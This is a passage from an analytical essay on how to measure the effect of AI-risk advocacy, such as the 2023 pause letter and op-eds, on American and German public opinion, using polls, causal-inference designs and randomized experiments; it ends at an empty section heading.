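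Later polls are mixed on whether the concern of 2023 lasted. Pew's figure for general unease stayed at about half, while YouGov's figure for fear of extinction fell by 10 points from 46 percent between April 2023 and the end of 2024. A critic could cite YouGov to argue that the warnings about extinction had worn off, and a supporter could cite Pew to argue that the public had stayed worried. YouGov's question is closer to what the advocates were warning about, but without a poll from before the letter, nobody can tell whether the 46 percent was itself a temporary peak.

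National averages can also hide large movements. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the series down by age:

| Age | December 2022 | July–August 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 52% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, while the national figure did not change. Results for a single age group are noisier than those for the whole sample, but changes that large are probably real. An op-ed, open letter or protest that raised concern among younger adults and lowered it among older ones could also leave the national figure unchanged.

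Readers can easily pick the polling trend that suits their view, as two polls from September 2026 show. Quinnipiac described the results of its question on harm in daily life as little changed, at 53 percent compared with 55 percent in March. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reported on an Economist/YouGov poll from the same month. A reader could cite Quinnipiac to argue that Coxon's resignation had little effect, or YouGov to argue that it alarmed the country. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the resignation, and a question about daily life is a poor measure of it because Coxon was warning about a threat to people's lives, not about whether chatbots are useful.

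### What the questions measure

Current polls about human extinction from AI give figures from about a quarter of Americans to about three-quarters, depending on the question. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, completed in early June, in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

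These questions measure different things. People can worry about something they think is unlikely, such as a house fire. "How concerned are you?" can mean "how likely do you think it is?" or "how bad would it be?", and we don't know which one a given person is answering. Roser takes Quinnipiac's figure to mean that 73 percent believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair if any risk above zero counts, but it would be wrong to say that 73 percent expect a catastrophe.

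YouGov's second poll of April 2023 suggests that people readily say they are concerned about a threat. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. When YouGov named no cause, 43 percent were concerned about humanity ending, yet 46 percent were concerned about AI ending it and 66 percent about nuclear weapons. Nobody should be more worried about one cause of extinction than about extinction from any cause, so naming the cause must have made people more likely to express concern.

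Reporters can further blur the difference between seeing a risk and being afraid of it. Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll, said that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

Support for AI policies is distinct from worry about extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That is more than the share who worried about human survival, so some of these people must want standards for other reasons. An advocate who wants regulation could therefore succeed without persuading anyone that extinction is likely. Even if the advocate did persuade many people of that, AI might still not decide their vote.

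The answer options also change the results. In March 2026 an Economist/YouGov poll let people say that AI's effects on society would be equally positive and negative, and YouGov (2026) reported 47 percent negative and 16 percent positive. A few weeks later, YouGov's other survey offered "neither positive nor negative" instead. The negative share was almost the same, at 46 percent, but the positive share was 31 percent. Someone who compared the two polls without reading the questions could wrongly conclude that the share of people with a positive view had nearly doubled in a month.

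Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that most Americans call AI's present impact on society mixed, while 35 percent call it negative and 10 percent positive. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll that Roser includes, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent extremely good. In all five of Roser's surveys, more people were negative than positive. This pattern is more reliable than any single percentage because it appears however pollsters phrase the question, but it holds only for questions about AI in general. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* reports that Americans were almost evenly split when Ipsos asked in 2025 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

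How polls handle "not sure" answers can make a trend appear or disappear. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, 2 percent thought it was too slow and 16 percent were not sure. In late September, AP-NORC found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow, which left almost nobody undecided (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Opinion seems not to have moved in those seven months if we compare the 63 and 64 percent figures. But if we exclude Pew's undecided respondents, 75 percent of the rest said "too quickly", and the share seems to have fallen by about 10 points.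 Neither comparison is reliable, because we don't know what Pew's undecided respondents would have said if they had had to choose.

A single poll measures how many people hold a view, but however well the question is worded, the result doesn't show why they hold it. The 73 percent in Quinnipiac's poll may have started to worry because of open letters, films, using chatbots or fear for their jobs, and the percentage would be the same in each case.

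When Tegmark credited the letter with polls in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, he treated the level of support as evidence of what caused it. One such figure, YouGov's 69 percent, came from a question that described the letter, so no pollster could have asked it before the letter existed. Pollsters could have asked the plain version, without that description, at any time, and it got 57 percent in April. These polls don't rule out that most Americans would already have supported a six-month pause in February, before anyone had publicly proposed one.

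## Separating one episode from ChatGPT and other simultaneous events

To measure how the Future of Life Institute's pause letter changed public opinion, evaluators have to estimate how Americans would have answered polls in April 2023 if it had never been published. They can base the estimate on evidence such as the trend before the letter, opinion on a different issue, or the answers of people interviewed just before it became public. Social scientists have several designs for this, and each works best when nothing else happened at the same time. The pause letter is a hard case because it became public two weeks after GPT-4 was released and on the same day as Yudkowsky's op-ed.

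### Extending the earlier trend

The least demanding design is the interrupted time series, which needs only one outcome, measured the same way many times before and after the episode. The evaluator fits a line to the earlier measurements and extends it past the episode, as an estimate of the counterfactual. The usual formula is

*Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − t₀)Dₜ + error*

where *Yₜ* is the outcome at time *t*, *t₀* is the date of the episode, and *Dₜ* is 0 before that date and 1 afterward. The old trend is *a + bt*, the sudden jump is *c*, and the change in slope is *d*.

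Estimates of the letter's effect on German news coverage depend on how much coverage we assume there would have been without it. According to bpb's *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz*, the country's 34 leading print and online news outlets ran an average of 113 articles a month about AI in 2022. In the first five months of 2023 they ran 365, 552, 500, 576 and 674. The monthly average rose from 472 in January–March to 625 in April–May, so if coverage would otherwise have stayed at its January–March average, the letter added about 150 articles a month. If coverage would instead have followed a straight line through the first three months, it would have reached 607 articles in April and 675 in May, slightly more than the outlets ran, and the letter added nothing. But three months of data are weak evidence of a trend. If coverage had leveled off by February, at about 526 articles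 a month, the letter added about 100 a month.

The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued without the episode. This is doubtful if the trend was already changing beforehand, and ChatGPT changed many AI trends only four months before the letter. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that English-language media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, and that news articles increasingly linked AI with danger. The letter and the op-ed also appeared during those six months.

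Opinion data are scarcer. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a weekly survey of Americans that ended in April 2022 and a daily one that began in April 2024, so neither covers the letter. Even daily data can leave the date of a change uncertain. In a 2026 update, Jones estimated from the data when the trend turned, and found that support for AI development stopped rising and began to fall around 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, or a 95% margin of about 37 days either way. With the same margin, a turning point estimated at 29 March 2023 could lie anywhere from 20 February to 5 May, a period that includes GPT-4's release, the letter, the op-ed and Hinton's departure from Google.

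*MeMo:KI*, a German opinion monitor run by the Center for Advanced Internet Studies and the University of Düsseldorf, is a better series for evaluating the letter. It surveyed the public every month from May 2020 to January 2024. Each survey covered about 1,000 internet users and asked about the risks of AI, according to the project's introduction, *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence*. An evaluator could use the series to see whether worry was already rising before the letter. Monthly figures still can't separate the letter's effect from that of the op-ed or of people's growing experience with GPT-4.

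### Comparing AI with another issue

A difference-in-differences study adds a second series that the episode should not have affected. The evaluator subtracts its change from the change in the series of interest:

*estimate = (AI after − AI before) − (comparison after − comparison before)*

Here is an invented example. Support for regulating AI rises from 50 percent before the letter to 58 percent after it, while support for regulating social media rises from 46 to 51 percent. The estimate is

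*(58 − 50) − (51 − 46) = 3 points*

The subtraction removes whatever made people keener on regulating technology in general, such as a scandal at a large company. It also makes the estimate less precise, because it combines the sampling errors of four percentages. With 1,000 separate respondents for each,

*margin = 1.96 × √(4 × 0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 6.2 points*

The true effect could be anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 9. To detect a 3-point effect reliably, a pollster would need about 8,700 people for each percentage, or 35,000 interviews in all. Asking the same people both questions reduces the margin of error, because someone who likes regulation will tend to favor both kinds. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.5, the margin falls to 4.4 points.

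The main assumption, known as parallel trends, is that without the letter, support for the two kinds of regulation would have changed by the same amount. A larger sample does not make this more likely to be true. We have good reason to doubt it, because millions of people were trying ChatGPT, a startling new AI product, and nothing comparable was happening in social media. Support for regulating AI might have risen faster than support for regulating social media even without the letter, in which case the 3 points include the effect of GPT-4 as well as the effect of the letter.

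Earlier polls can reveal the problem. Suppose that in December 2022, 44 percent wanted to regulate AI and 45 percent wanted to regulate social media. By March, support had risen 6 points for regulating AI and 1 point for regulating social media, so AI had gained 5 points on social media before the letter came out. A further 3-point gain in April would be unremarkable. Similar trends through 2021 and most of 2022 would not help much, since they would show only how support moved before ChatGPT existed.

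The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If the letter made people warier of technology companies in general, it also raised support for regulating social media, and subtracting that increase removes part of the letter's effect from the estimate.

Comparing countries would avoid some of this if there were a country where people used ChatGPT as much as Americans did but hardly heard of the letter. Germany doesn't qualify, because the letter "caused a stir" there, according to bidt's *Little trust in the state when it comes to AI regulation*. Switzerland looks more promising because it has separate German, French and Italian media, so an evaluator could check whether opinion moved most where the letter got most coverage. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked representative samples there about seven uses of AI in decision-making.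 The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and the shift differed between language regions, perhaps partly because their media covered AI differently. But the surveys took place in January–February 2022 and July–August 2023, so any regional difference could equally reflect coverage of ChatGPT, Hinton or the one-sentence statement. Respondents also read a definition of AI that gave Siri and self-driving cars as examples, so their answers may not reflect their views on extinction risk.

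Evaluators can also compare people by how much AI news they see. The German monitor asked about this, and the Lamarr Institute's *(No) opinion on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 30.8 percent of respondents noticed an AI story at least weekly in December 2022 and 35.5 percent in January 2023. The rise was small even though outlets ran more than three times as many AI articles in January as in an average month of 2022, so it would be rash to assume that the letter reached everyone in a country where it was news. If worry rose more in April among people who followed AI news, the letter might be the reason, but those people were probably also more likely to have tried GPT-4.

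*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of difference-in-differences in which exposure varies by degree. For the letter, an evaluator might measure exposure by counting the stories about it in each region's newspapers.

### Blending several comparisons

Social media is a debatable comparison for AI, and another evaluator might prefer gene editing or nuclear power and get a different answer. The synthetic control method replaces that choice with a weighted blend. The evaluator picks the weights that make the blend track the AI series as closely as possible before the episode, then measures how far the two diverge afterward:

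*estimate = AI after − (w₁ × issue 1 after + w₂ × issue 2 after + …)*

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. To continue the invented example, suppose that support for regulating gene editing goes from 56 to 57 percent. A blend of 60 percent social media and 40 percent gene editing matches AI's 50 percent before the letter:

*0.6 × 46 + 0.4 × 56 = 50*

Afterward, the weighted average is 0.6 × 51 + 0.4 × 57 = 53.4, so the estimated effect is 58 − 53.4 = 4.6 points, not 3.

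A blend of polls on other issues, such as social media and gene editing, is a believable comparison for the AI polls only if it followed them through many ups and downs before the episode. Matching a single earlier poll is easy and proves little, so the method needs a long run of identical questions on several issues. A poor match before the episode is a reason not to use the method. Even a perfect match through 2022 would not separate the episode's effect from ChatGPT's, because neither social media nor gene editing had a product launch like that one. The method is easier to apply to Google searches than to polls, because daily search data exist for thousands of topics, but a search shows only that someone was curious.

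### Interviews on either side of the announcement

Sometimes news breaks while a survey is under way. *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, by Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, explains how to use such a survey to estimate the event's effect. The estimated effect is the average answer of people interviewed after the event minus the average for people interviewed before it.

The most promising way to separate the letter's effect from GPT-4's is to compare people who answered a survey before the letter with people who answered the same survey after it. In a survey that ran from 22 March to 4 April 2023, everyone would have answered after GPT-4's release, but only some after the letter. GPT-4's effect could still have been growing during that time, so the comparison would only partly separate the two effects.

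An evaluator who compares people surveyed before and after an event makes two main assumptions, one of which is that nothing else separates the two groups' circumstances. Muñoz and his co-authors give the example of the 2016 terrorist attack in Nice, which happened on Bastille Day, so a change in opinion might be due to either the attack or the holiday. The letter and the op-ed present the same problem, and comparing opinion by day can at most estimate their joint effect. The institute also chose when to publish the letter, possibly because concern was already rising.

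The other assumption is that the same kinds of people answered the survey before and after the event. The paper's main example is the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015, which happened in the middle of a long survey. People interviewed after the attack rated their satisfaction with the government 0.88 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale. But they were also younger, better educated and harder to reach, because interviewers find retired people at home early in a survey and spend weeks trying to reach the others. Keeping only interviews within 20 days of the attack made the groups more alike and cut the sample from 1,867 people to 310. After the researchers reweighted those interviews to match the groups and allowed for differences between regions, the estimated increase was 1.07 points.

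The attack dominated French news, but many Americans never heard of the letter. If some people in the later group missed the news, the result is the average effect on everyone who could have heard it, which is smaller than the effect on those who did.

 

Most of the known surveys from that spring began too late:

| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Timing relative to the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS, Germany | Monthly, May 2020–January 2024 | About 1,000 a month | Before and after |
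| Baumann and colleagues, Switzerland | January–February 2022 and July–August 2023 | 1,514 and 1,488 | Before and after, but 17 months apart |
| YouGov, US | 3 April and 7–11 April 2023 | 20,810 and 1,000 | After only |
| Centre for AI Risks & Impacts, Germany (reported by bidt) | April 2023 | 2,500 | After only |
| Jones, US | Weekly to April 2022, daily from April 2024 | 11 a day since 2024 | Nothing within 11 months |

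Rethink Priorities, a research organization, also polled 2,444 Americans on 14 April, again too late. The German monitor is the most promising source. If its interviewers questioned people both before and after 29 March, and the files record the date of each interview, an evaluator could make the comparison now. Excluding interviews from 28 and 29 March would be wise, since *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) dates the letter's main publicity to the 28th.

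An organization that plans an open letter knows the date in advance, so it could make the letter's effect much easier to isolate by paying for a poll the day before. Two polls as large as YouGov's of 3 April, one before the letter and one after, could have detected a change as small as about 1.4 points, although weighting would raise that minimum somewhat.

The shortest window so far is a single evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, before and after they heard about the danger. Hardly any outside news can reach the audience in that time. But people who go to such a talk are not typical, and some may give the answer they think the speaker wants.

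### Using busy news days

An instrument is something that changes how many people hear a warning but has no other connection to the outcome. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, by Eisensee and Strömberg, used competing news as an instrument. It covered about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 and found that the US government's decision to send relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with other big stories, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't affect how much help victims need, so they probably influenced relief by pushing disasters out of the news.

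The calculation is a ratio:

*effect of coverage = change in outcome on busy days ÷ change in coverage on busy days*

According to a passage quoted in *natural disasters and news media bias* (2017), a large increase in competing news lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. Dividing 3 by 4 gives 0.75, so coverage raised the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. This estimate applies only to disasters on the edge of being newsworthy, since an earthquake that kills thousands would make the news even during the Olympics.

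Researchers who study protests use rain in much the same way. But there are too few open letters about AI for this method to work well. If busy news lowers the chance of coverage by 4 percentage points, it would keep only about two letters in fifty out of the news, and an evaluator studying a single letter has nothing to compare it with. The competing news must also have no effect of its own on the outcome. An election would crowd out a letter about AI, but it would also change who writes the laws. And if advocates wait for quiet days to publish their best work, letters that appear on busy days will do worse for reasons unrelated to coverage.

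### Three roles for ChatGPT

People often say that an evaluator should "control for ChatGPT". Whether that is right depends on what ChatGPT was doing.

ChatGPT certainly also drew attention to AI. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that more people tweeted about AI after its release, and Google searches rose too. GPT-4 had a separate effect. *Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) found that the share of neutral posts on the Chinese network Weibo fell significantly after GPT-4's release. An evaluator has to remove such effects, ideally by comparing people who had the same experience with chatbots but differed in whether they had seen the letter.

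ChatGPT may also have been a condition that made the letter persuasive. Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for some twenty years, and a reader who had just watched a computer write a decent essay might take such a warning more seriously. Suppose that the share of people worried about AI would have been as follows:

| Invented figures | No letter | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | 40% | 40% |
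| ChatGPT | 48% | 53% |

In these figures, the letter would have achieved nothing without ChatGPT, but ChatGPT did exist in March 2023, and the letter added 5 points to what ChatGPT had done alone. Crediting ChatGPT with the whole 13-point rise would hide that contribution. It would be better to estimate the letter's effect separately for people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't. The letter's dependence on ChatGPT also matters to advocates, because a letter that worked in 2023 might have failed in 2021.

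ChatGPT and GPT-4 also helped cause the advocacy, as the letter's demand to stop at GPT-4 shows. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports interviews with early signatories about their reasons for signing. Such interviews can help show how much the new models prompted people to sign. If GPT-4 both prompted the letter and worried the public, an evaluator of the letter has to adjust for GPT-4. Someone estimating GPT-4's total effect should not adjust for the letter, because the letter was one of the ways GPT-4 changed opinion.

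Adjusting for chatbot use can also go wrong if the letter changed it. Suppose that 60 percent of chatbot users are worried and 40 percent of other people, both before and after the letter, while the share of people who use chatbots doubles from 20 to 40 percent. Overall worry rises from 44 to 48 percent:

*before: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44*

*after: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48*

An evaluator who adjusts for chatbot use will find that the letter had no effect. That is correct if GPT-4 brought in the new users. But if the letter made people curious enough to try a chatbot, and using it worried them, then the letter caused the whole rise in worry and the adjustment hides it. Muñoz and colleagues warn against adjusting for anything the event could have changed. Evaluators can safely adjust for whether people used chatbots before the letter, which is a reason to interview the same people before and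 after it.

### Placebo dates and other checks

A placebo test repeats the analysis where the true effect should be zero. The simplest kind replaces the letter's publication date with another date. In the German data, the monthly article count rose by 76 from March to April, just after the letter, but it had risen by 187 from January to February, when there was no letter. The April rise alone therefore doesn't show that the letter increased coverage.

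An evaluator with daily data can repeat the analysis on many false dates. If the letter had no effect, its date would have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest jump among 20 comparable dates. An evaluator using a synthetic control can run the same test on issues instead of dates, by building a blend for each comparison issue and checking whether AI departs from its blend more than the others do from theirs.

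*Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* (Frese, 2026) reports tens of millions of placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. Standard methods should find a false effect in 5 percent of these tests, but they found one in more than 10 percent. This happened mainly because the kinds of people answering changed as the surveys went on and because opinion was already drifting. A barely significant result from such a survey is therefore weak evidence that the letter helped or hurt.

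Of the 44 published studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, 33 tested whether the two groups were alike, but only 6 tried placebo dates. Researchers also have a reason to run weak placebo tests, because a placebo test supports their design when it finds no effect, and a test with a small enough sample will usually find none.

Another check is to measure a second outcome that the rival cause should change and the letter should not. For GPT-4, that might be how well people think AI can write. If that opinion jumped at the end of March along with worry about extinction, GPT-4 becomes a more likely explanation for both. If only worry jumped, the letter or the op-ed becomes a more likely explanation.

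Placebo dates matter most for social media, where the samples are so large that almost any change is statistically significant. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared Reddit posts before and after releases of AI models, and 58 of the 60 changes it tested were significant. The researchers had picked out the largest changes for each release, so only repeating the analysis on ordinary dates could show how many to expect without a release. The Twitter study of the pause letter compared tweets from the two weeks before and after the letter. When automatic sentiment scoring did not show the change that the researchers believed they had seen, they counted keywords instead. They may have been right about the change, but a measure chosen in that way needs testing on other dates or other data.

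Evaluators can now use Jones's daily survey to run such tests on newer episodes, including Coxon's resignation in September 2026. An evaluator could compare the 30 days before the resignation with the 30 days after, then repeat the comparison at dozens of earlier dates. At 11 interviews a day, each 30-day period would include 330 interviews, enough to detect a change of about 11 percentage points in the share who support developing AI. With longer periods, the evaluator could detect smaller changes, but more of that autumn's other news could affect the results.

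## What randomized experiments show about op-eds and warnings

Americans weren't randomly assigned to hear about the pause letter, so evaluators have to guess what its audience would have thought without it. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who sees an article and use the views of those who didn't see it to estimate what the readers would have thought otherwise. ChatGPT and the rest of the news reach both groups equally, so they don't bias the comparison.

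### Op-eds and news stories

Op-eds can change readers' minds by a surprising amount. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested five real op-eds on 3,571 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. All five op-eds made libertarian arguments, such as for a flat tax in the United States. Each participant read one op-ed or none, and then all answered the same policy questions.

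On all five topics, readers moved toward the author's view, by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. If half of the people who read nothing agreed with the author, about 70 percent of the readers did. Readers' views on the other four topics hardly changed, so they were probably responding to the arguments and not just trying to please the researchers. Both Republicans and Democrats moved toward the author's view, but Republicans moved further.

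The researchers asked the same questions again 10 and 30 days later, without showing the op-ed again. About half of the effect remained after 10 days, and it faded little more by day 30. They suspect that part of the effect fades because an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind only briefly, and that the rest lasts because readers also learn information from it.

The researchers repeated the experiment on 2,181 journalists, congressional staffers, academics, financiers and other professionals, using four of the op-eds. These professionals were harder to persuade than the first group. The average effect was 0.28 standard deviations instead of 0.52, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, and agreement rose by 12 points instead of 20. Only about 7 percent of the professionals they emailed took part, and busy officials who ignore surveys may also ignore op-eds.

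Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that paid the participants and whose scholars wrote four of the op-eds. The researchers registered most of their analysis in advance, but not how they divided people into those who agreed and those who didn't, and the 20-point figure depends on that division. They also compared Republicans with Democrats instead of presenting the machine-learning analysis they had registered for finding differences between groups. They disclose both changes. A flat tax is also easier to accept than the idea that AI will kill everyone, so an op-ed like Yudkowsky's might have a much smaller effect.

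In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) randomized when news outlets published articles on a subject. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. Two to five outlets at a time agreed to write about one subject within a broad area such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on the subject, and flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would appear. They did this 35 times.

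On the first day, Americans posted 19.4 percent more tweets about the broad policy area than they otherwise would have. Over the week, they posted about 13,000 extra tweets, or 10.4 percent of a normal week's volume, and the effect was gone by the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' side. These estimates are rough. The researchers stopped collecting data once the result was statistically significant, and they said the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to twice their estimate.

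Three small magazines can increase national discussion of a topic for a few days. Every major newspaper covered the pause letter, so it presumably increased discussion much more. But a tweet mocking a letter also counts as discussion, and more discussion of AI doesn't necessarily mean more worry about it.

News reports may also teach people facts without changing their politics. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, to compare the effects of reading true and false news. They ran four experiments, each with between 3,251 and 4,296 participants, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Which article people read had a large effect on their factual beliefs, but roughly none on their political attitudes or policy preferences. Similarly, a report on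 the one-sentence statement might teach readers that many experts fear extinction without making them want a halt. But the researchers compared true stories with false ones, so they would have missed any change in attitudes that both versions caused.

### Warnings about AI

The largest experiments on AI warnings are the three that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 American and British participants in all. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

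Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. When they used a ten-point scale in June, the effect was 0.31, about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered. Five headlines give readers less exposure to an argument than an op-ed does, and Hoes and Gilardi don't report whether the effect lasted.

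Advocates have also run tests. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, reported one in Georgiadis (2023), *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*. In a follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, the group asked people for a rating from 0 to 10 before and after they saw an article or video about the danger. It also asked whether they would vote for a moratorium on AI development. Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, and 52 percent became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks.

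Ratings like these are hard to interpret without a group that saw something unrelated. People who answer a question, read a warning about AI, and then answer the same question again can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. The participants may also be unusual. The Observatory uses Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A reader of the 2023 study's *Paper Summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that 74 percent of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

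The Existential Risk Observatory's best idea may be a survey question that doesn't mention AI. Since December 2022, it has asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counted those who name AI, robots or computers (*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*). An experimenter could ask this a week after showing people a warning, when they would be less likely to connect the question to the warning.

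The study of the March 2026 Harvard book talk had no control group either. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the talk. The respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, assuming that AI companies went largely unhindered, rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

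Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took that survey was about 4.4 points, not 6.4. Soares was also the evening's speaker, and 93 percent of the 89 people who answered both surveys agreed before the talk that extinction from AI should be a global priority. So the survey is some evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of newcomers who chose to attend, but very weak evidence about anyone else.

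Some advocates have concluded that they shouldn't talk about extinction at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

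The researchers infer that extinction "is not an effective theme for engaging the public," but a ranking of messages can't establish that. Suppose a message about jobs makes 6 percent more people willing to sign a petition, and a message about extinction makes 4 percent more willing. Extinction would rank last even though it worked, just as it would if it put people off. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed a group that saw no message. The petition's purpose also matters to an advocate, because someone who fears for their job may want retraining or unemployment benefits and have no interest in an international halt.

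Hardly any of this research measures whether a warning makes people trust the messenger less, which is what a critic of the airstrike sentence wants to know. *AI X-risk in the News* does look at trust, but it tests whether people's trust in a media source made its warning more effective. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, from support for regulation to belief in conspiracies, but not trust in the people who warn about AI. Researchers could easily add a question about that, as others have done in experiments on scientists who take political positions.

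### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics object to warnings about extinction even if the warnings work. The editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today," in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes. They called such narratives "fearmongering" and wanted serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. The critics mean harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Some add that talk of doom suits technology companies by drawing attention away from what their products are already doing.

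Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. If the critics are right, people who have just read about extinction should care less about present harms than people who have read nothing. The estimated effects were:

| Rating of AI's present harms | First measured | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is of causing them | +0.18 on a five-point scale (February) | +0.12 on a five-point scale, +0.14 on a ten-point scale |
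| How likely they are | +0.36 on a ten-point scale (May) | +0.07 on a ten-point scale |
| How much they would matter | −0.42 on a ten-point scale (May) | +0.11 on a ten-point scale |

Only the 0.18 result is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it is in the opposite direction from what the critics predicted. The fall of 0.42 is very close to significance, and a critic could fairly have cited it in May 2024, but it didn't recur in the larger June sample. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

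That is good evidence against one version of the objection, that scaring people about future dangers makes them care less about present ones. But the critics are often talking about politicians. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, but a minister with time for one AI bill has to choose between them, as does an editor with one free page or a foundation with a fixed budget.

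According to the University of Zurich, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems." A test of the stronger objection would have to make people divide limited attention. Researchers could give legislative staff an article about extinction or an unrelated one, then ask them to divide ten days of hearings among several AI problems, though this would show only what staff do in an exercise.

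### What a survey experiment leaves out

In a survey experiment, everyone in the treatment group gets the article, but outside it people choose what to read, and they often choose what they already agree with. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* found that people avoid news outlets they don't know, but that unfamiliar outlets persuade the people who do read them about as much as familiar ones do. A very persuasive article could therefore go unread by almost everyone it could persuade.

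Outside experiments, readers also see opposing arguments. Someone who read Yudkowsky's op-ed on Wednesday might have read a column ridiculing it on Thursday. Experimenters can imitate this by also showing some participants the reply, as YouGov did with critics of the pause letter, but they have to guess how many real readers would see it.

Most people who encountered the *TIME* op-ed probably heard only what it said about airstrikes, and hearing only that could have had the opposite effect from reading the whole piece. An experiment to measure the effects of both the op-ed and its news coverage would need at least three groups: one that reads the op-ed, one that reads a typical news story about it, and one that reads neither.

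A survey experiment also usually exposes people to a message once, while a campaign does so many times. We can't work out from the effect of a single article whether a tenth warning would convince someone who ignored the first nine or bore them.

For reasons like these, Coppock and colleagues suggest their estimates may be an upper bound. They cite Jerit, Barabas and Clifford, who tested newspaper stories in a laboratory and in ordinary life. The stories had large effects on some attitudes in the laboratory. In the field, only one of 17 outcomes changed significantly, though many people may not have read the papers they were sent.

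### From readers to the whole country

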